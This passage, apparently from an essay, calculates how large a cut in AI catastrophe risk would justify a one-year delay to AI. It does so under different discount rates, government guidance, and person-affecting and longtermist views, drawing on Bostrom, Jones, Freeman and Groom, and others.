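| 100 years | 0.65 points | 0.65 points | 6.1 points |
| 1,000 years | 2.9 points | 0.48 points | 2.0 points |
| 10,000 years | 4.5 points | 0.04 points | 0.14 points |
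| 1 million years | 4.7 points | 0.0004 points | 0.001 points |

Without a ceiling, a longer future increases the loss from the slowdown relative to the loss from a catastrophe, but with a ceiling it reduces that relative loss, as it does for any postponement with a fixed end date. If the end also came 18 years later, the threshold would fall below zero, as it does for a pure postponement with a moving end date. At a discount rate of 2%, the ceiling makes almost no difference because the years after people reach it are discounted so heavily.

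With a risk-aversion coefficient of 2, welfare has a ceiling even if consumption grows without limit. A year of life is now worth six years of today's consumption and can never be worth more than seven. At a 2% discount rate, a cut in catastrophe risk of only 0.18 percentage points would then justify a delay that permanently lowers growth by 0.1 percentage points. This threshold falls to zero as the discount rate does.

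Cowen himself expects something close to a ceiling of this kind. When Wiblin asked whether technology could make life a hundred or a thousand times better, Cowen doubted it and guessed that life could become twice as good and quite a bit longer. Under logarithmic utility, doubling the value of a year of life requires a 400-fold rise in consumption, which would take about 300 years at 2% growth.

He thinks progress could continue even after people were as happy and fulfilled as possible, because they could increase the number of people living such lives, and he sees no obvious limit to that. But he thinks the world will probably end before they finish, and that humans may never leave the solar system. His best guess is an average population of about 10 billion, lasting for centuries but not for 50,000 years. If the world ended after 300 years, before either welfare or population had grown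 beyond those limits, the threshold would be about 1.5 points.

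## How the discount rate changes each answer

Someone who cares about the distant future nearly as much as the present should accept a one-year postponement of AI (a time shift) for a very small gain in safety, but should demand a large gain before accepting a delay that slows growth forever. The table gives the break-even risk reduction, in percentage points, at four discount rates. It applies the formulas already derived to the running example, with a baseline risk of 10%. The time-shift figures assume that AI doubles welfare.

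| Effect of a one-year delay | ρ = 5% | ρ = 2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time shift | 2.05 | 0.81 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Permanent loss of 1.33% of welfare | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 | 1.22 |
| Growth of 1.9% instead of 2%, forever | 0.28 | 0.65 | 1.14 | 3.60 |

A discount rate works like a time horizon. At 5%, an endless stream of constant welfare is worth as much as 20 undiscounted years of it. At 2% it is worth 50 years, and at 0.1% it is worth 1,000. Lowering the rate makes the year lost in a time shift a smaller share of the total, but it also gives more weight to the distant centuries, when slower growth does most of its harm. A permanent loss of 1.33% is the same share of the total at any rate.

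At a 5% discount rate, the time shift therefore requires the largest cut in risk and slower growth the smallest, while at 0.1% the order is reversed. At 2%, the largest required cut is less than twice the smallest, so someone who discounts at that rate can get a rough answer without knowing which kind of loss a delay would cause. At 0.1%, the largest is 90 times the smallest, so the dispute between Krier and Nadeau over whether lost progress is permanent matters most to people who discount very little.

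Tom Houlden's extension of Jones's model gives a separate check on the time shift. He supposes that AI raises growth to 30% a year at a 1% annual risk of extinction, and that a six-month pause lowers that risk to 0.95% or 0.9%. In the cases he tried, the pause raised welfare only if extra consumption kept much of its value as people got richer, and if either the discount rate was low or the pause achieved the larger risk reduction. At best the pause made the future 3.27% more valuable, and in some other cases it made the future around 0.4% less valuable. Discounting caused those losses because the pause delayed the benefits of growth.

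### How far the pattern depends on the example

Changing some of the inputs would change the thresholds in the table without affecting the pattern across discount rates. If AI made life ten times better instead of twice as good, every threshold for the time shift would double. If the delay lowered growth by 0.05 percentage points instead of 0.1, the thresholds in the last row would roughly halve. The pattern does depend on some strong assumptions, however. The next table relaxes three of them, using logarithmic utility throughout.

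| Effect of a one-year delay | ρ = 5% | ρ = 2% | ρ = 1% | ρ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consumption stays 8% lower but grows at 2% a year | 1.14 | 1.04 | 0.91 | 0.28 |
| Consumption starts 8% lower and 3% of the gap closes each year | 0.76 | 0.48 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Growth of 1.9% instead of 2%, until consumption is 1,000 times today's | 0.28 | 0.64 | 1.00 | 0.38 |

When consumption keeps growing, an 8% loss takes a smaller share of welfare as time passes. A lower discount rate gives more weight to those later years, so it reduces the cut in catastrophe risk needed to justify a one-year delay that causes a level loss. As the discount rate falls, the required cut shrinks slowly within the ordinary range of rates and steeply below it.

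A gap that closes behaves even more like a time shift. At a discount rate of 0.1%, the two have the same threshold to two decimal places.

The figure of 3.60 points for slower growth is the most fragile in the first table. At a discount rate of 0.1%, much of the loss occurs more than 1,000 years from now, when 2% annual growth would have raised consumption about 400-million-fold. If consumption is capped at 1,000 times today's level, the threshold rises to about one point as the discount rate falls, then drops as the rate falls further.

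The length of the future also matters much more at low discount rates. At a rate of 0.1%, the threshold for a time shift is 0.04 points, but if a good future lasts only a century, it becomes 0.42 points with a fixed end date and −0.44 points with a moving one.

### What belongs in the rate

Before choosing a column of the table, we need to know what the discount rate is supposed to include. Governments often build theirs from the *Ramsey rule*, which combines several reasons for giving less weight to later benefits. Freeman and Groom (2026), in *Green Book Discount Rate Review*, set out the version used by the British Treasury, which commissioned their independent review:

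r = δ + μg + L

δ is *pure time preference*, the rate at which welfare counts for less merely because it comes later. The term μg allows for growing wealth, where g is the growth rate of consumption per person and μ measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. L is an allowance for catastrophic risk. Before the review, the Treasury set δ at 0.5%, μ at 1, g at 2% and L at 1%, which gave a discount rate of 3.5%.

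The result, r, is a rate for discounting money, whereas ρ in the formulas here discounts welfare. Pure time preference belongs in both rates, but the wealth term belongs only in r.

Suppose someone consumes $40,000 a year and loses 8% of it, or $3,200. After 35 years of growth at 2%, people consume twice as much, so an 8% loss costs $6,400. Under logarithmic utility, each of those later dollars adds half as much welfare, so the welfare loss is the same in both cases. A calculation in dollars needs the wealth term to scale down the later loss. The formulas for delay already compare amounts of welfare, so including the wealth term in ρ would scale down the later loss twice.

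Counting wealth twice overstates the cut in risk needed to justify a time shift and understates the cut needed to justify slower growth. The Treasury's old rate is 3.5% with the wealth term and would be 1.5% without it. Using 3.5% instead of 1.5% raises the threshold for a time shift from 0.60 to 1.42 points and lowers the threshold for slower growth from 0.83 to 0.39.

The wealth term would also be far too small if AI raised growth as much as its developers hope. At 10% growth, μg would be at least 10% instead of 2%. Discounting AI's benefits in dollars at an official rate therefore applies a rate based on ordinary growth to benefits that depend on extraordinary growth.

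### The chance that the future never arrives

The Treasury's old allowance for catastrophic risk is harder to classify because, according to Freeman and Groom, it combined existential risk, people's own risk of dying and the risk that a project becomes obsolete, in proportions that nobody had specified. These risks need separate treatment.

The risk that something other than AI ends humanity's future in any given year belongs in ρ. Houlden notes that the discount rate in Jones's model can represent this risk. If it is 0.1% a year, welfare a century away should count for about 10% less, because there is about a 10% chance that nobody will be alive then. But the risk has to be realistic. A rate of 1% a year would mean a 63% chance that humanity's future ends within a century. Ord's upper limit on natural extinction risk is only 0.001% a year, and at that rate the threshold for a time shift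 is 0.0004 points.

The discount rate ρ must exclude the risk of AI catastrophe, because p already includes it and adding it to ρ would count it twice. A 10% risk spread evenly over a century is about 0.1% a year. With no other discounting, adding that 0.1% to ρ would lower the threshold for endless slower growth from 4.7 points to about 3.6.

The discount rate should also exclude any danger that AI would remove, such as a 0.1% yearly risk of a ruinous nuclear war, because the earlier calculation already adds 0.09 points to the threshold for the extra year of exposure. Similarly, someone who has assumed that the future ends after a century shouldn't raise the rate to allow for that ending.

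If we don't know how large the yearly risk is, we should average the value of the possible futures, not the rates. Suppose the risk is equally likely to be 2% or 0.1% a year. At constant welfare, the future would last 50 years on average in the first case and 1,000 in the second, so we should expect 525 years. The lower risk has more influence on this average because the future would last longer under it. An expected 525 years corresponds to a discount rate of about 0.19% and a threshold of 0.08 points for a time shift. Averaging the two rates instead would give 1.05% and a threshold of 0.42 points, about five times too high.

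People's own risk of dying is a reason to discount only if we count just the people alive today, because in total welfare the people born later replace those who die. The Treasury's remaining concern, obsolescence, resembles a delayed world catching up, which the rate at which the gap closes already covers.

### The rates governments use

HM Treasury's *Green Book supplementary guidance discounting* gave Britain's headline discount rate as 3.5% in February 2026. The University of York (2026) reports that the November Budget cut it to 3%.

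To reach 3%, Freeman and Groom kept pure time preference at 0.5%, lowered expected growth to 1.5% and raised μ to 1.25. They then subtracted half a percentage point because the risk of severe economic disasters makes saving more valuable. That gave 1.875%, which they rounded up to 2% after looking at bond yields, a survey and practice abroad. Finally, they added a percentage point because most public projects bring larger benefits when the economy does well, which is when people need them least. So only half a percentage point of the 3% comes from treating later welfare as less important.

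In the United States, the guidance has moved back to higher rates. The White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) uses Circular A-4 to tell agencies how to weigh the costs and benefits of regulations. EDGI's *Changes to EPA’s COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* explains that the Biden administration's 2023 version replaced rates of 7% for investment and 3% for consumption with a single rate of 2%. OMB withdrew that version in February 2025 and restored the 2003 one, according to *Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4*. Two months later, Vought (2025) restored the 1992 version of the guidance for federal programmes in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*. OMB's *Discount Rates for Cost-Effectiveness Analysis of Federal Programs* (2026) updates a different set of rates, which do not apply to regulations or to cost-benefit analysis of public investment.

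The next table shows what happens if we put these rates directly into the formulas. All thresholds are in percentage points.

| Rate | Time shift | Permanent loss of 1.33% of welfare | Growth of 1.9% instead of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7% (US, investment) | 2.90 | 1.22 | 0.21 |
| 3% (US, consumption; UK, headline) | 1.22 | 1.22 | 0.45 |
| 2% (US, 2023 version) | 0.81 | 1.22 | 0.65 |
| 1.5% (UK, health before the review) | 0.60 | 1.22 | 0.83 |
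| 0.5% (UK, pure time preference alone) | 0.20 | 1.22 | 1.84 |

The first three rows are a poor guide to delaying AI because their rates are for money. The 7% rate is the least suitable. It reflects what HM Treasury describes as the return on funds that the government would otherwise have left in the private sector, an approach Britain used until 2003. That return is useful for deciding whether to tax people to build a bridge, but it has no bearing on how much a life 50 years from now matters.

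The old British rate for health is closer to ρ. It was 1.5% because the Treasury left out the wealth term, arguing that a healthy year doesn't lose value as people get richer. Freeman and Groom think a separate rate is an unnecessary complication. They would convert health into money each year, let its value rise with incomes, and then discount it at the same rate as everything else. If the value of health rose by 2% a year, a 3% rate would amount to about 1% for health, and at 1% the threshold for a time shift is 0.40 points.

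Their review also proposes a rate of 1.5% for projects that protect society against severe shocks, such as preparations for a pandemic. This rate still discounts money, and it is lower because money is worth more to people whom a disaster has made poor. The formulas here don't need such an adjustment, although a delay that made AI safer might count as such a project, because they already weigh the good and bad outcomes by how much welfare each contains.

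For benefits further away, the review recommends lower rates: 2.5% for years 31 to 75 and 2.25% after that. If we apply this schedule to a time shift and extend the last rate forever, the threshold falls only slightly, from 1.22 points to about 1.1. The recommended rates decline because it is uncertain how fast the economy will grow, which is again a reason related to wealth and not to ρ.

Freeman and Groom advise against using a standard discount rate for decisions of this kind. They say that small changes in the rate alter the answer too much beyond 125 years, and that a transformational project may change the economy's growth rate. In both situations they recommend modelling welfare directly, which the break-even formulas do in a very simple way.

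### Whether later welfare should count for less

Once we remove wealth and the risk of extinction from the discount rate, only pure time preference remains, and the dispute about it is ethical. At a pure rate of 2%, one death today counts as much as seven deaths a century from now, or about 480 million in a thousand years. Even at 0.5%, one death today counts as much as nearly 150 in a thousand years. The later victims would suffer and lose just as much. It is hard to see why the date alone should make their deaths matter less, and both Ord and Cowen reject the idea.

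Special ties are a plausible reason to give later generations less weight, but they don't support a constant yearly discount rate. Most people think it's acceptable for parents to care more about their own children than about strangers, so perhaps it's also acceptable for a generation to care more about itself and its grandchildren than about remote descendants. But people born in 2500 and people born in 2600 are equally strangers to us, and a 2% rate gives the first group seven times the weight of the second. Special ties would justify reducing the weight over the first few generations and then keeping it constant.

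A second defence of pure time preference is that morality would demand too much without it. Suppose that halving everyone's consumption for 20 years would make welfare 0.1% higher for the next 10,000 years. Under logarithmic utility, people would lose the equivalent of about 2.3 years of present welfare, and later generations would gain the equivalent of ten. Many people would still think it wrong to impose that sacrifice on anyone. But they could limit how much a generation has to give up without claiming that later welfare is worth less. Such a limit would reflect their reason for refusing more accurately, and it would leave people free to help the future when that requires little sacrifice.

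Another argument, a democratic one, is that people are impatient and governments should respect what they want. Jones's fuller model separates two rates that this argument conflates, one at which individuals discount their own later years and another at which society discounts the lives of later generations. A man's preference for a holiday now over one in ten years doesn't show how he thinks the government should treat people who aren't born yet. Freeman and Groom found few good measurements of what people want on that question. They kept the 0.5% based on the best available evidence and expert opinion, and they want officials to publish undiscounted benefits for projects that span generations, so that people can argue about fairness separately.

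The last reason for discounting is that, without it, the value of an endless future can be infinite, which is where the growth-rate formula failed. A small yearly chance of extinction is enough to make the value finite, unless value grows in step with output. But wanting a finite sum is no reason to believe that later people matter less.

These arguments support limits on sacrifice and some partiality towards people close to us fairly well, but they give little support to a constant rate of pure time preference. Rejecting that rate doesn't reduce ρ to zero, because the future might still not arrive. If something other than AI has a 0.1% chance of ending it each year, the cut in risk needed to justify the delay is 0.04 points for a time shift and 3.60 for endless slower growth. Adding Britain's 0.5% for pure time preference makes the first threshold six times as large, at 0.24 points, and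 lowers the second to 1.64.

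## Counting only people who are alive now

If we count only people alive today, the main harm of a one-year delay is that some of them will die before AI can help them. Assuming AI would end ageing, the delay in the running example is justified if it cuts the risk of catastrophe by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A model by Bostrom implies a threshold of 2.2 points, but it assumes a death rate about three times the real one.

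A *person-affecting view*, as the term is used here, counts only the interests of people who already exist. A catastrophe would still be terrible on this view, because it would kill about eight billion people. But the loss of a future that might have lasted a million years would not make it any worse, because the people who would have lived in that future don't exist yet.

### Where the 97% comes from

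Bostrom counts only people alive now when he compares launching superintelligence with never launching it. As the first section explained, he finds that launching raises their average life expectancy as long as the chance that it kills everyone is below 97%. He estimates that people have about 40 years left without superintelligence, by subtracting the world's median age, a little over 30, from a life expectancy of about 73, and rounding. If superintelligence goes well, he assumes that everyone would face the death rate of healthy people in their early twenties in rich countries, which is about 0.07% a year. At that rate, people would live another 1,400 years on average. He considers this a cautious figure, because superintelligence might also prevent many of the accidents and infections that kill young people.

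Bostrom notes that the result leaves out the option of waiting for a safer launch and depends on a huge medical gain. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, launching would raise life expectancy only if the risk were below 33%, or below 67% if it also made life twice as good. He also leaves out future generations and what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as whether we live in a simulation. He writes that his analysis does not by itself support any particular policy, and in a note above the online version he advises readers not to fixate on the specific numbers.

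### The threshold for a one-year delay

Bostrom also models the choice of when to launch superintelligence. In this model, m₀ is the share of people who die each year before superintelligence arrives, and m₁ is the share who die each year after a successful launch. He sets m₀ at 1/40, or 2.5%, and m₁ at 1/1,400, or about 0.07%. If a death rate never changes, average remaining life is one divided by that rate, so these rates correspond to 40 and 1,400 years.

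We can use his model to find the break-even cut in risk for a single year. If people launch now with a 10% risk of catastrophe, they can expect 90% of 1,400 years, or 1,260 years. If they wait, they first get almost a year of ordinary life. About 97.5% of them survive until the launch, and each survivor then has a slightly better chance of another 1,400 years. The two options are equal when

(1 − p)/m₁ = (1 − e^(−m₀))/m₀ + e^(−m₀)(1 − p + Δ)/m₁

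For small death rates, this gives approximately

Δ* = m₀(1 − p) − m₁

The first term is the share of people who die during the delay, multiplied by the chance that AI would have gone well for them. The second term lowers the threshold slightly because the delay adds a year of ordinary life, which is worth 1/1,400 of the life that AI offers. In the running example, the threshold is 2.25 − 0.07, or about 2.2 percentage points.

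This agrees with the formula for the best launch date in the appendix to Bostrom's paper, under which waiting is best until the yearly fall in risk shrinks to m₀(1 − p) − m₁, where p is the remaining risk. For example, if the risk starts at 20% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, Bostrom finds that the best wait is 8.1 months. By then the risk is 18.6% and falling by about 2.0 points a year, which equals the threshold at that risk. If the risk starts at 10%, the same rate of safety progress would remove only one point in the first year, so launching immediately is best in his model. If safety work instead halved that 10% risk each year, the best wait would be about 19 months.

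The equation has the same form as the one for a pure postponement, but the death rate replaces the discount rate, and the ratio between the two lifespans, 35, replaces the improvement in welfare. A one-year delay reduces the value of the benefits by 2.5%, as a 2.5% discount rate would, because that share of the people alive now will die during the delay. Someone who counts only existing people will therefore see delay as a loss even if they reject discounting on principle.

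### How many people die in a year

The annual death rate of 2.5% does not match Bostrom's own figure of 170,000 deaths a day, which is about 62 million a year, or 0.76% of the world's 8.2 billion people. At 2.5%, more than 200 million people would die each year.

The discrepancy arises because his model gives everyone the same chance of dying in every year of their life. A 30-year-old woman is actually very unlikely to die this year and much more likely to die in 50 years' time. This simplification doesn't affect his comparison of launching with a ban, which depends only on the average lifespan. But the harm from a one-year delay depends on how many people die during that year.

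With a death rate of 0.76%, the threshold in the running example falls from 2.2 points to about 0.6, so the delay would have to remove about a sixteenth of the risk instead of more than a fifth. The correction matters even more when the baseline risk is low. At a baseline of 1%, the threshold is 0.7 points, so a delay could be worthwhile if it removed most of the risk, whereas at Bostrom's death rate even removing all of it would not be enough.

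The best waiting times also become longer. If the risk starts at 20%, if safety work removes a tenth of it each year, and if 0.76% of people die each year, the best wait is about 11 years instead of eight months. This is somewhat of an overestimate because the death rate among people alive today will rise as they age, but the best wait would still be years rather than months.

All these figures depend on the assumption that AI would make old people young again. A man of 90 who dies during the delay therefore loses 1,400 years of life, as much as a child does. If treatment could only stop further ageing, the oldest people would have less to gain. The threshold would then be lower, because so many of the people who die each year are old.

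### If AI does less for medicine

The next table shows how the threshold changes with the medical gain. It uses the actual death rate and does not discount later years. The middle rows assume treatment adds a fixed number of years to a person's remaining life, and the last row assumes it ends ageing.

| Average years left if AI goes well | Life as good as now | Life twice as good |
|---|---|---|
| 40 (no medical gain) | −0.26 points | 1.03 points |
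| 60 | 0.06 points | 0.91 points |
| 140 | 0.42 points | 0.78 points |
| 1,400 | 0.62 points | 0.65 points |

If AI would neither lengthen nor improve anyone's life, the threshold is below zero, because a delay gives everyone one more safe year before they face a risk that brings them no benefit. If AI would add 20 years of life, the threshold is only slightly above zero. So if longer life is the only benefit, a strong case for hurrying requires a very large medical gain.

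The pattern is different if AI also makes life twice as good. With no medical progress, each person has about 40 years left whether or not AI is delayed, but a delay still harms them by replacing one of their good years with an ordinary one. That loss is large in a life that short but trivial in one of 1,400 years, so the threshold falls as lives get longer.

We may also doubt that AI will end ageing. Suppose there is only a 10% chance that a successful launch would do so, and that otherwise lifespans would stay as they are. The threshold is still 0.44 points, because 1,400 years is so long that even a 10% chance of it accounts for most of the average remaining lifespan. This result depends on counting every year equally. For someone who values 1,400 more years only twice as much as 40, the same 10% chance gives a threshold of about −0.1 points.

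If doctors needed ten years after AI arrives to test treatments and make them widely available, delaying AI by one year would still postpone the cure by a year, and people would still die during that year. A long development time therefore doesn't by itself reduce the harm from delay. Delay does less harm if people can live longer without advanced AI. If medicine had already reduced everyone's death rate to that of a healthy young adult, very few people would die during a one-year delay. Without discounting, almost any improvement in safety would then justify the delay.

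Bostrom models this possibility. In one of his scenarios, with a starting risk of 50% and a discount rate of 3%, the best pause lengthens from 1.3 years to 6.3 if death rates fall that far before the launch. At a discount rate of 1.5%, it is about 15 years. He doesn't estimate how likely such a breakthrough is, although it could greatly change his recommended waiting times. The omission matters much less for a one-year delay, because a breakthrough decades from now would come too late for people who die in the coming year.

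### Discounting, quality of life and risk aversion

Bostrom adds assumptions to his model one at a time. The table shows how long it is best to wait in each version if safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year.

| Assumptions | Best wait if the risk starts at 20% | Best wait if the risk starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Every year of life counts equally | 8 months | 9.4 years |
| Later years discounted at 3% | 2.6 years | 11.3 years |
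| Life also twice as good after AI | None | 6.7 years |
| Extra years also have diminishing value | 1.1 years | 8.4 years |

If AI lengthens life but doesn't improve it, discounting makes delay easier to justify. Most of the extra centuries of life are far in the future and count for little, whereas a catastrophe would kill people soon. At a discount rate of 3%, the cut in risk needed to justify a one-year delay falls from 0.62 percentage points to about 0.3.

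If AI also makes life much better, discounting favours haste, because a delay means giving up a better life next year, which is barely discounted. With a 3% discount rate and a doubling in the quality of life, the threshold rises to about 1.9 points. Without discounting, that doubling hardly changes the threshold over a life of 1,400 years. Two people who care only about existing people and agree about the medicine could therefore have thresholds that differ by a factor of six because they disagree about how much AI will improve daily life.

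The last row of the table reflects risk aversion about length of life. Bostrom draws on studies in health economics and uses a curve on which 1,400 years are worth about 14 times as much as 40 years, instead of 35 times. People with these preferences are more reluctant to risk the life they have, so the best waits are longer.

But he applies the curve to the average lifespan of the whole population. If we apply it to each person separately, it lowers the threshold for a one-year delay only from 0.62 points to 0.60. Someone who dies while waiting and someone whom AI kills both lose a chance at a very long life, so valuing that life less reduces both losses by nearly the same proportion. Doubts about the value of living for centuries are a strong reason to prefer a ban to a risky launch, but they have little effect on the case for a short delay if AI would end ageing.

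### Different thresholds for old and young

An average threshold hides very large differences between people. The next table gives the threshold for someone who cares only about their own lifespan and expects AI to end ageing.

| Person's chance of dying in the coming year | Threshold |
|---|---|
| 0.07% (a healthy 20-year-old) | Just below zero |
| 0.15% | 0.06 points |
| 0.76% (the world average) | 0.62 points |
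| 10% (someone very old or ill) | 9.9 points |

A healthy 20-year-old loses almost nothing by waiting a year and should accept the delay for almost any reduction in catastrophe risk. Someone with a one-in-ten chance of dying this year should refuse to wait unless the delay removed nearly all of that risk. Bostrom compares superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. The comparison fits the second person much better, because the 20-year-old could put off the operation for many years.

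Old and sick people account for most deaths, so most people have a lower chance of dying this year than the average. If everyone voted purely in their own interest, a majority would support a delay that cut the risk by much less than 0.6 points. The average required cut is higher because a minority stands to lose so much from a delay.

Bostrom thinks that giving priority to the worst-off strengthens the case for speed. He argues that poor people have fewer years left than people in rich countries, although they are younger on average. If we gave double weight to everyone who would die during the delay, the threshold would roughly double, to 1.3 points.

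That conclusion depends on who counts as badly off. The old have the stronger claim if it is people with few years left, but the young do if it is people who have not yet had much life. Bostrom rejects the second standard with an example. A 10-year-old and a 20-year-old will both die at 30 unless they receive a treatment that would let them live to 50, and there is only one dose. He finds it implausible that the 10-year-old has a stronger claim, since both would otherwise die at the same age, and thinks it more reasonable to look at a person's total lifespan. In rich countries this standard also tends to favour speed, because today's young people can expect to live longer than most of today's old people will.

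He also considers the idea that a life is full at about 70, after which more years add little. On that view, most of the deaths during a delay would matter less, and a catastrophe would deprive young people of the years that matter most. He accepts that much longer waits would then be best. But he suspects that the idea is attractive only because old age now brings illness, loneliness and pain, which AI might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two-thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. This is good evidence that old people want to go on living even in poor health, but it doesn't settle whether their claim to another century is as strong as a child's claim to reach adulthood.

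People also care about their families. A grandmother might accept a later launch for the sake of her grandchildren, and a young man might want an earlier one for the sake of his parents. Bostrom guesses that these concerns roughly cancel out.

### Objections to counting only existing people

Many people care about what happens after their death, including to people not yet born. Häggström says he does, and objects that Bostrom considers only people's concern for others alive today. Bostrom acknowledges in a footnote that people may have preferences about future generations, but his calculations leave out these preferences.

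We can include such preferences without giving future people any claims of their own. Suppose that people care as much about humanity's survival as about the rest of their own lives, and that a one-year delay would not harm humanity's prospects if AI then went well. A catastrophe would then destroy twice as much of what they value, and the threshold would fall from 0.6 points to about 0.3. If they cared only a tenth as much, it would stay close to 0.6. How much people care is hard to establish. Governments plan for nuclear waste that will be dangerous for centuries, but they also borrow money that later taxpayers will have to repay.

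Bostrom notes in another footnote that the risk in his model could stand for the expected share of humanity that dies, which leads to a related objection. In the comparison with a ban, a 97% chance that everyone dies is therefore equivalent to certain death for 97% of people, with 1,400 years of life for the rest. Hardly anyone would agree to the second bargain. Anyone who cares even slightly about humanity's future should think the first is worse, because the second at least leaves survivors who could have children and rebuild.

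The objection shows that life expectancy is a poor guide to which risks are acceptable, but the two bargains may be wrong for different reasons. The second involves deliberately killing people and creates extreme inequality between those who die and those who live for centuries, while a risk that everyone shares equally does neither. Bostrom claims only that life expectancy would rise, and his later models allow for other considerations, but launching at a high risk is often optimal in them too. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of it each year, the best time to launch is when the risk is still about 21%, even after including discounting, a better quality of life and risk aversion.

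Häggström is especially troubled that launching immediately can be the best choice in the model even at a 95% risk. This happens only when safety work makes little or no progress, so waiting achieves almost nothing and the choice is nearly one between launching and a ban. He also considers it paternalistic to tell people who would refuse such gambles that they have misunderstood their own interests.

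Häggström's most personal charge is that Bostrom has put himself in a position to use a "motte-and-bailey" tactic: he could claim that the world should hurry and, when challenged, retreat to the modest claim that hurrying follows from one ethical view, which he need not endorse. Häggström thinks researchers are responsible for what they choose to publish first, particularly if the rest may come too late. Bostrom says he originally planned to analyse the interests of future generations too, but left this for later work that "might never get done".

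The paper states in its subtitle and again in its conclusion that it considers only existing people, and it leaves other perspectives for future work. The analogy with surgery could still mislead readers, because the catastrophe in the model would leave no survivors, unlike the death of a patient. But the calculation is useful even to people who don't accept the view behind it. For example, someone who is unsure whether future generations count needs to know what follows if they don't.

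The choice of view also affects how developers might behave. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, an earlier analysis of the same trade-off, finds that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, and that selfish people who value their own survival should accept even more. It warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk, because better techniques could lead a selfish developer to launch at a risk that humanity should still refuse.

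### Why other studies of existing people favour caution

Economists who ask what existing people would pay for safety tend to reach more cautious conclusions. In a 2025 paper, Jones finds that spending at least 1% of output to reduce AI risk is worthwhile in most of the cases he considers, and more than 8% on average. He doesn't need to count future generations to justify large sums. Carl Shulman and Elliott Thornley similarly argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis, based on what citizens would pay to protect themselves, supports much more prevention of catastrophes in general than governments undertake, without relying on *longtermism*, the view that improving the distant future should be a major moral priority.

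These conclusions differ from Bostrom's mainly because people in the willingness-to-pay studies give up income for safety, while people in Bostrom's model give up their chance of living for centuries if they die during the wait.

The cut in risk needed to justify a one-year delay depends heavily on whether AI would have prevented deaths during that year. If a statistical life is valued at $10 million, cutting the risk of catastrophe by one percentage point is worth $100,000 to each person. If the delay costs people only 8% of their income for one year, the average American loses about $6,800, and a cut in risk of about 0.07 percentage points would justify it. If AI would have prevented all deaths during the delay, each person faces an extra 0.76% risk of dying, based on the world's average death rate. At the same value per life, that risk costs $76,000, about 11 times the loss of income.

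Using a higher value for each life would not help to justify the delay, because it would give more weight to deaths during the wait as well as to deaths in a catastrophe. A higher value of life supports more caution when people give up income for safety, but it has almost no effect when the sacrifice is other people's lives. Jones's model of growth and extinction, described earlier, shows the same change, since people in it accept much larger risks once AI also reduces mortality.

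The two kinds of study therefore conflict less than they seem to. Someone who expects AI to end ageing could support spending 8% of output on safety research and still oppose a one-year delay, because the money would reduce the danger without making anyone wait for treatment. They should prefer the delay only if the extra year would cut the risk by more than about 0.6 percentage points in ways that more money could not.

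## Counting all future generations

Someone who gives future people the same weight as people alive today, and who expects a good future to last a billion years, should accept a one-year delay to AI for a cut in risk of about one part in a billion, if the year is all that is lost. Small chances of permanent harm matter far more to such a person than the lost year. For example, a 1% chance that the delay becomes a permanent ban raises the break-even cut to about 0.9 percentage points, roughly ten million times as much.

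### Why one point of risk can be worth ten million years

Long before he modelled the interests of existing people, Bostrom (2003) considered how delay affects everyone who could ever live. *Astronomical Waste* starts with the energy that stars radiate into empty space. An advanced civilisation could use it to support life, so each year that energy goes unused is a loss. Bostrom assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes ours, contains about 10¹³ stars. If each star could support ten billion people, 10²³ people could live there at once, and each second of delay would mean more than ten trillion fewer lives. If the stars powered computers that simulated human minds, the loss would be about 10²⁹ lives a second.

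Bostrom concludes that reducing the risk of catastrophe matters more than speed, even though hardly any other good deed could create the ten trillion lives gained by avoiding one second of delay. A catastrophe would lose the same number of lives for every second of the future it destroyed. At ten trillion lives a second, a year's delay loses about 3 × 10²⁰ lives, while extinction at the start of a billion-year future loses a billion times as many. The number of lives per second affects both losses equally, so the ratio between them depends only on the length of the future.

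Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay would last years or decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so Bostrom says that removing one percentage point of risk would be worth a delay of "over 10 million years". In the running example, the exact figure is 11 million years, because a 91% chance of a future that is 1.1% shorter has the same expected value as a 90% chance of the whole billion years.

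For a one-year delay, ℓ is one in a billion and the threshold is 0.9 × 10⁻⁹, or 0.00000009 percentage points. That is about twice the earlier figure for a billion-year future with a fixed end date, because the earlier calculation counted the value of a year of ordinary life during the wait. Here, that value is negligible compared with the value of a settled supercluster.

Bostrom concludes that standard utilitarians, who want the greatest possible sum of welfare, should simply minimise existential risk. But people who care only about those already alive would have to balance safety against speed, because they would also need progress to arrive soon enough to save those people.

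Bostrom's argument assumes that value adds up across people and that later welfare counts about as much as present welfare. He thinks the argument still holds with some discounting, but a constant yearly rate would have to be extremely low. At 0.1% a year, cutting the risk by one percentage point would justify a delay of about 11 years instead of 11 million.

The argument also works only if the delay postpones the future without otherwise changing it, including how many worlds people settle and how well they live there. Starlight wasted during the delay can't be recovered, so even the loss Bostrom describes is permanent in a sense, but it is tiny because stars burn so slowly.

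### Small chances of a permanent loss

Even a vast future doesn't shrink the threshold for a permanent loss, which stays at 1.2 points if all later welfare is 1.33% lower.

Few people could be sure that a one-year delay would do such lasting damage, but even a small chance of it is enough to change the answer. To account for this uncertainty, ℓ can be set to the fraction of value lost multiplied by the chance of losing it. The table assumes a good future of a billion years and no discounting.

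| Effect of a one-year delay | Break-even risk reduction, in points |
|---|---|
| Pure postponement | 0.00000009 |
| 1% chance that all later welfare is 1.33% lower | 0.012 |
| 1% chance of a permanent ban that loses everything | 0.91 |
| All later welfare certainly 1.33% lower | 1.2 |

The second threshold is more than a hundred thousand times the first. A one-in-13-million chance of the 1.33% loss would be as bad as the postponement. So to show that a permanent loss is unimportant, a patient person needs to say how unlikely it is, not just that it is very unlikely.

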